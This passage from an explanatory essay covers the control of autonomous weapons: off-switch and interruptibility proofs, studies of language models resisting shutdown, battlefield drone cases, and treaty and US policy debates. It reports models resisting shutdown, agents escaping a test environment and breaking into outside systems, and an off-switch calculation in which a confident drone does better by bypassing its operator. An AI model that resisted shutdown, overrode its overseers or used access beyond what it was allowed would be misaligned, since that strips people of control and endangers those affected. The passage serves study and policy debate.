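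They also leave open the case of an interruption that the learner knows about in advance, such as a ceasefire at noon. A drone that earns points only until noon might attack faster as noon approaches, without ever resisting the order to stop. When drones learn in a group, interrupting one can also change what the others experience. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) addresses this problem.

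The second proof concerns a machine that has a reason to let people stop it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that can act at once, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, a person can approve the action or switch the robot off. The robot's only aim is to do what is good by that person's standards, but it is unsure what those are.

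Suppose a drone estimates an 80% chance that an attack would be worth 10 to its operator and a 20% chance that it would cost her 30, because she would object to the damage. Its options are worth:

- Attack at once: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2
- Switch itself off: 0
- Propose the attack and wait: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Waiting is best because the operator will stop the attack if it would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, a robot of this kind never does better by disabling its off switch, and does strictly worse if it is uncertain whether the action is good or bad.

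The result changes when the person makes mistakes. Suppose the operator makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the attack is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

Waiting is better than attacking at once as long as e is below about 43%. But if the drone is 99% sure that the attack is good, attacking at once is worth 9.6 and waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.2e. The drone should then bypass any operator who is wrong more than about 3% of the time. An overconfident drone is therefore hard to stop, while one that is too unsure is of little use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the child switch it off.

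The proof covers a single decision in which the person is the robot's only source of information about what it should do. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its switch, consult them and then decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot may have reason to disable its switch even when the person is perfectly rational, if the two have different information. A drone might detect a launcher that smoke hides from its operator. Giving the operator more information can even make the drone less likely to wait.

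Hamilton's drone does not meet the main assumption, because it pursues points rather than its operator's wishes. A drone that did meet the assumptions would still defer to its operator's values, whatever they were. If she wanted to kill the civilians in a village, her power to stop the drone would not protect them.

### How plausible these routes are

Uuk and colleagues reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that might lead an advanced AI agent to escape control. They rated the evidence for loss of control "weakly plausible" overall. This rating describes the strength and direction of the evidence, not the probability of losing control.

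Six of the eight properties received the same rating: agency, pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, persuasion, exploiting flaws in a reward, self-preservation and strategic deception. Strategic deception had the most evidence behind it. The two studies of whether an AI could copy itself without help had opposite results, and the evidence was slightly against models understanding their own situation. That last result may be out of date, because the review covers systems only up to mid-2025 and AISI has found that current models often recognize when they are being tested.

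No study in the review gave convincing evidence that its results would carry over to real use. Uuk and colleagues note that responsible researchers may never be able to get such evidence for the most dangerous properties. For example, nobody should give a drone live missiles to test whether it would attack its operator. The review also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favored striking results, so the research as a whole might look less alarming.

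Tests of whether language models resist shutdown have also had mixed results. In a leading study by Schlatter and colleagues, models working through a series of questions learned that asking for the next one would shut them down. Some leading models resisted in some situations, but *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that most of the results for the other twelve models might count as evidence against widespread resistance. Still, most models resisted more often when their standing instructions told them to allow shutdown, a result cited in *The Law of Stop* that should worry a military.

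*ShutdownMod* (2026) uses more realistic programming tasks. Some agents that didn't shut down said they were putting the task first. This fits the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. An agent wouldn't need to fear death to behave this way, though the reason it gives may not be the real cause of its behavior.

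Skeptics reply that today's weapons are far too narrow to form such plans. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that Hamilton's story could not have happened as described. Scharre said that learning systems often do surprising things, but rarely because they understand their situation and turn on their controllers. More often, he said, they take directions literally or find a flaw in the reward.

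This reply is convincing for most weapons. A network that labels vehicles in aerial images has no information about an operator, a veto or a radio tower, so it can't plan to destroy the tower to escape the veto. A missile that homes in on radar signals can't either.

The reply is weaker for a drone that learns from rewards in a simulator, because it could acquire the habit by accident. If stray shots hit the tower in one of every 10,000 simulated missions, a million missions would include about 100 such accidents. If the drone scored more after each of them, training could strengthen whatever led to the shot, even if the drone didn't understand why its score rose. This could happen only if the simulator included a tower that the drone could destroy and the drone could keep earning rewards afterward. Engineers can check both conditions and look for the habit before the drone carries a real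 missile.

Narrowness also doesn't protect against a badly chosen proxy or gradual changes in the field. A drone can attack a power station or become less careful about whom it shoots without having a plan.

A general-purpose agent built on a language model has learned from a great deal of writing about operators, radio towers and off switches, and it can write a plan that involves all of them. Whether it could carry out the plan depends on what its software lets it control. A model that only suggests targets cannot fly a drone to the tower, but one that controls the drone's navigation and missiles might be able to.

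## What autonomous weapons have done in the field, and the rules states have agreed

Some weapons have reportedly killed people without an operator choosing each target, though most of what we know about them comes from one side of a war. These weapons were much simpler than one that could plan against its operators, and there is no public evidence that any weapon has made such a plan.

### The gas station in Zaporizhzhia

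On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times based its account on Ukrainian experts, officials and forensic investigators who had examined the wreckage. *NYT* (2026), from the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, summarizes the findings. The drone that killed the three people was a Molniya, which looks like a small model airplane, and it flew in a group of about six that sent out no radio signals. The drones had video cameras but no antennas through which an operator could reach them. Inside, investigators found Nvidia minicomputers that cost a few hundred dollars each. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) notes that Nvidia doesn't sell this computer in Russia, but buyers can get it through resale markets.

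The investigators believe that an operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a gas station. Stored images of the terrain help it stay on course. As it gets close, it picks a final target by itself, such as a propane tank, which its developers have trained it to recognize. Most reports therefore call the drone fully autonomous. But a lawyer could argue that the tanks at one gas station are a "specific target group", which would make the drone semi-autonomous under the American definition.

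The drone apparently never reached any tanks. Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026) reports that it hit a wall on its way to the gas station and that the debris killed the three civilians. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. We can learn little from the deaths about how well the drone chose targets, since it may not have chosen one yet. The fault seems to have been in its steering, so the case is closer to a malfunction than to a wrong goal.

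The evidence that nobody was steering the drone by radio is fairly strong. Reporters photographed the Nvidia computer in two similar drones, and before the attack Ukraine had found another with a camera and no antenna. The evidence that the drone could choose its own target is weaker, because a drone without an antenna might be flying to fixed coordinates. That claim depends on the drone's code, which Ukrainian experts could read because the computer had no encryption. They said the code showed which kinds of targets the drone had learned to attack. Ukraine has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons, and the Times article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people.

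Nothing in these reports suggests that the drone learned in the field. It was trained before launch and had no radio link to send its last pictures back for retraining.

Even if the drone had flown perfectly, its behavior would have shown little agreement with human morality. A drone that looks for propane tanks and never counts people behaves as though k, the weight of each civilian life in the convoy rule, were zero. If the investigators have described the Molniya correctly and completely, it ignores civilians because its designers left them out, not because it learned to from bad examples. Other people then sent it to a gas station in a city.

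Such drones are still unusual. According to Meduza, both armies have used machine vision on a large scale only to lock onto a target that an operator has already chosen. Ukraine says that Russia has been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. A former Ukrainian defense minister has said that Ukraine is testing in Crimea an AI that selects its own targets. Nobody has reported any deaths from it there.

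### Terminator mode near Bakhmut

Ukraine may have killed people with autonomous drones two years earlier. New Scientist published the original report on June 10, 2026, according to Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових* (2026) relays his description of quadcopters that flew to the front line and then switched on an AI "Terminator mode", which was supposed to find and attack any target in a set area.

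Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the test involved ten drones. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said. Drones with human pilots inspected the area afterward and found "a couple of soldiers, one truck". Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024, and treats it as unconfirmed.

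This account comes from one manufacturer, and the deaths were inferred from what the second group of drones found. The soldiers could have died in some other way, since that part of the front was heavily contested. InternetUA adds that nobody knows how well the drones chose targets compared with human pilots. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems, in which people always make the key decisions.

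Tom's Hardware stresses that this was neither an accident nor an AI gone rogue. If the account is true, the drones did what their users wanted. They also had very little moral judgment to make, because they were instructed to attack anything in the area without distinguishing fighters from everyone else. If a drone had killed a medic who entered the area to reach a wounded soldier, it would have followed its orders, but the killing would have broken the law. Whether the test was lawful therefore depended on what its planners knew about who was inside the area. None of the reports mentions any learning during the test.

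### The Kargu-2 in Libya

An earlier case attracted a lot of attention on much thinner evidence. In March 2021, a United Nations panel of experts released a report on the civil war in Libya. Newshub's *Drones that kill without human input already used in conflicts* (2021) quotes the report's description of Turkish-made drones that could attack without a data link to their operator, "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Libyan government forces had used one such drone, the Kargu-2, against supply convoys and retreating fighters. Just Security reports that some analysts concluded the Kargu-2 had been fully autonomous. Its manufacturer, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator is meant to carry out the drone's precision strikes from start to finish.

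The panel described how the drones had been programmed, but its description doesn't establish what happened in any particular attack. A drone could also work without a data link by following a truck its operator had already selected. The word "find" suggests that the Kargu-2 could search for targets too, but its operators may not have used that ability. The panel's report also doesn't make clear whether the drones killed anyone. Without a known victim or target, we can't say whether the weapon made a mistake, let alone which kind.

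The evidence about a Russian drone called the V2U also describes what the drone can do. According to Just Security, Russia deployed it in February 2025, and Ukrainian intelligence described it as autonomous. It can reportedly use AI to find, select and attack a target where jamming has cut off radio control.

### Older failures

Automated weapons killed the wrong people before any of them used modern learning methods. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries mistook a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 for incoming missiles and shot them down, killing three airmen. The people in charge of the system did not prevent these errors. Like the Patriot, the South African cannon that killed nine of the army's own soldiers in 2007 did not learn in the field, but it failed because of a malfunction rather than a misidentified target.

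### Whose values the weapons followed

The drone in Zaporizhzhia reportedly made a decision about propane tanks, and the people there died because it hit a wall. *It's Time to Rein in Lethal AI Drones* (2026) nevertheless describes them as victims of drones "making their own life-or-death decisions", and claims that armed AI agents in Ukraine are already escaping the few constraints their armies place on them.

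Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes, more accurately, that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". Near Bakhmut, the category was everything in an area. In both cases, the machine chose only which member of the category to attack. None of the known cases looks like a weapon acting on values of its own. If the Zaporizhzhia drone had flown past clearly visible tanks to hunt ambulances, and its designers could find no error in its camera or software that explained this, we would have reason to think it had learned a goal nobody gave it.

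AI agents without weapons have come closer. According to the same essay, two experimental OpenAI agents got out of a sealed test environment in 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. They were taking a hacking test and seem to have been looking for ways to do better on it. Anthropic's Claude broke into the systems of at least three other organizations during a similar exercise. Nobody with authority over the agents had approved the break-ins, so they went rogue in the sense used here, probably because they were pursuing success on the test as a proxy. A military that put such an agent in charge of a drone would have to worry about it going rogue in a way that the makers of a tank-recognizing Molniya do not.

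The lack of known cases is also only weak evidence that weapons don't go rogue. Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that when a drone is jammed in flight, nobody can verify what it detected or aimed at, even afterward. There are very few well-documented attacks, and by the calculation testers use, even 20 attacks with no rogue behavior would show with 95% confidence only that it happens in less than about 14% of attacks.

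The Molniyas that failed to explode could show whether the presence of people affects the weapon's choice of target, which the wreckage at the gas station cannot show. If their computers still hold the trained network, investigators could run it on pictures of gas stations with and without people nearby and compare the targets it selects.

A system can also follow people's values too closely. The essay repeats +972 Magazine's investigation of Lavender, a program that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender rated almost everyone there from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant, and helped produce a list of more than 37,000 people. Israel's military has denied using AI to identify militants. According to the magazine, the army approved the program two weeks into the war, although a random sample had shown errors in 10% of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700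 people were on it by mistake. Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because it did not fire at anyone. But somebody had to decide which score was high enough and whether a 10% error rate was acceptable, and training the program could not have settled either question.

### The Red Cross and unpredictable weapons

Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross called in 2026 for a complete ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. How such a ban would affect systems that learn depends on what counts as unpredictable.

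Castellanos-Jankiewicz uses the word broadly. Machine learning systems respond to countless details of their surroundings and can find opportunities that their designers did not foresee, so nobody can fully predict or explain their choices in advance. On that reading, the ban would cover nearly every weapon in which a trained network picks the target, and no human soldier could meet the same standard.

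Under a narrower reading, a commander would have to be able to predict a weapon's effects well enough to judge an attack before launching it. A network whose weights are fixed, and which aims a ship's defenses at incoming missiles, could meet this standard because the commander knows what kinds of objects it will fire at and roughly where. Even under this reading, it is hard to allow a weapon to keep learning in the field, because the commander's knowledge comes from tests done before its weights changed.

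Predictability alone isn't enough, though. The drones near Bakhmut were very predictable in one respect, because they were meant to kill everything in the area. The Red Cross also asks for "meaningful human control" over the use of force, which seems a better test for such a weapon. Applying it would require deciding how much control a person still has after choosing an area and pressing a button. Just Security notes that the phrase is no better defined than the others in the debate.

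### The November 2026 conference in Geneva

The members of the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. The convention has 128 members and decides by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the proposal failed. On November 21, the members agreed instead to spend two more years working out a possible accord.

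According to the legal news service Jurist, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. So for now, the convention has no specific requirements for autonomous weapons, including those that learn.

The United States favored voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the laws of war already govern autonomous weapons. It also cited a 2024 paper in which it had asked that the talks balance humanitarian concerns with national defense interests. Most participating governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one.

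Russia is right that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precaution apply whatever weapon an army uses. If the gas station was not a military objective, attacking it was already illegal without a new treaty. The treaty's supporters have a stronger argument about blame. Castellanos-Jankiewicz explains that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander is therefore unlikely to be prosecuted if a weapon, once launched and out of contact, kills someone in a way the commander could not foresee. Others hold that whoever deploys the weapon remains responsible for everything that follows and must still take precautions.

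Field learning would make that dispute harder to resolve. When jamming cuts a drone off from its operators, investigators can examine only the decisions people made before launch. If the drone stopped learning before launch, those decisions include all of its training, so investigators can ask whether the developers and the commander should have foreseen the result. If it kept learning after launch, its behavior depends partly on what it encountered, and the commander can more plausibly claim to have been surprised. Rules could address this by holding commanders responsible for the decision to let a weapon learn in the field. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants the companies that build these weapons to be liable, and objects that the experts' latest report assigns them no responsibility.

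Officials and campaigners judged the outcome differently. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called it a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The Red Cross regretted the lack of an immediate mandate to negotiate a binding agreement. Frederico Meyer, Brazil's ambassador, said technology was moving faster than diplomacy. The timing supports Meyer, since armies were already testing these weapons in Ukraine and the new draft isn't due until 2028.

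### Directive 3000.09 and the Senate's draft

The United States has had its own rules on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the original, describes the January 2023 version in *NOTEWORTHY* as the first major update. When it came out, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". It therefore doesn't ban weapons that learn in the field, even though they are hard to retest.

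The directive also requires that people can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't define the phrase. Just Security cites a 2016 statement in which American diplomats explained that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the situation. That is sensible for a rule that has to cover both ship defenses and drones over a city, but developers can't tell from the text how much a weapon may learn or when a person has to check the result.

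President Trump's June 2026 memorandum allowed 90 days for updating the directive. That period ended on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised version by early December. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that AI systems the military deploys should be "robust, steerable, controllable". If a system learned in the field, there would need to be some way to check that it still had these qualities afterward.

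The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to be more specific. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the draft defense bill that the committee finished on June 10. It largely endorses autonomous weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of them, but it sets conditions. Suppose an American company built an exact copy of the drone that the investigators described in Zaporizhzhia:

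| What the draft requires | The copied drone |
|---|---|
| Operators can supervise it | Fails, because nobody can contact it |
| Someone can intervene or end the attack | Fails once the drone has launched |
| Its controllers get adequate monitoring data | Fails, because it sends nothing back |
| It keeps records of how it selected targets | Could pass, if the records survived the explosion |

The last requirement would particularly affect weapons that keep learning in the field. A trained network has no written reasons to record, but a drone whose network stays fixed after training could store its camera images, and investigators could run the same network on them again. A drone that learned in the field would also have to store its weights as they stood at each attack, so that investigators could test the system that fired rather than a later version.

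The draft would also require tests in realistic conditions "against adaptive adversaries", which addresses a weakness of ordinary trials, where nobody tries to fool the weapon. It would also set up a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses, which could reveal a gradual change in a fleet before it killed anyone. But the Pentagon's budget request would cut funding for the office responsible for the tests by two-thirds, even though every retrained weapon would need to be tested again.

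### Anthropic and the Defense Department

American law allows a company to set stricter limits than the government does, and in February 2026 this led to an open dispute. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. It argued publicly that today's models aren't reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, and that using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. It did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, and argued that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, without a supplier's veto.

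Anthropic's argument is about how often the model would fail, which tests could partly settle, while the department's is about who should decide whether that failure rate is acceptable. A company knows more about its model's weaknesses, while an army knows more about the mission and what would happen if it didn't attack. Neither the company's executives nor the officers are elected, but the officers answer to an elected government. But "any lawful purpose" covers a great deal if the law prohibits no particular weapon and leaves "appropriate" undefined.

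The June memorandum may make such refusals riskier for suppliers. According to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the memorandum tells officials to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Depending on how officials interpret those policies, that could include a supplier that keeps ruling out certain uses. A refusal also covers only the company's own product, and even that may be hard to control. Nvidia doesn't sell its minicomputer in Russia, but investigators found one in a Russian drone.
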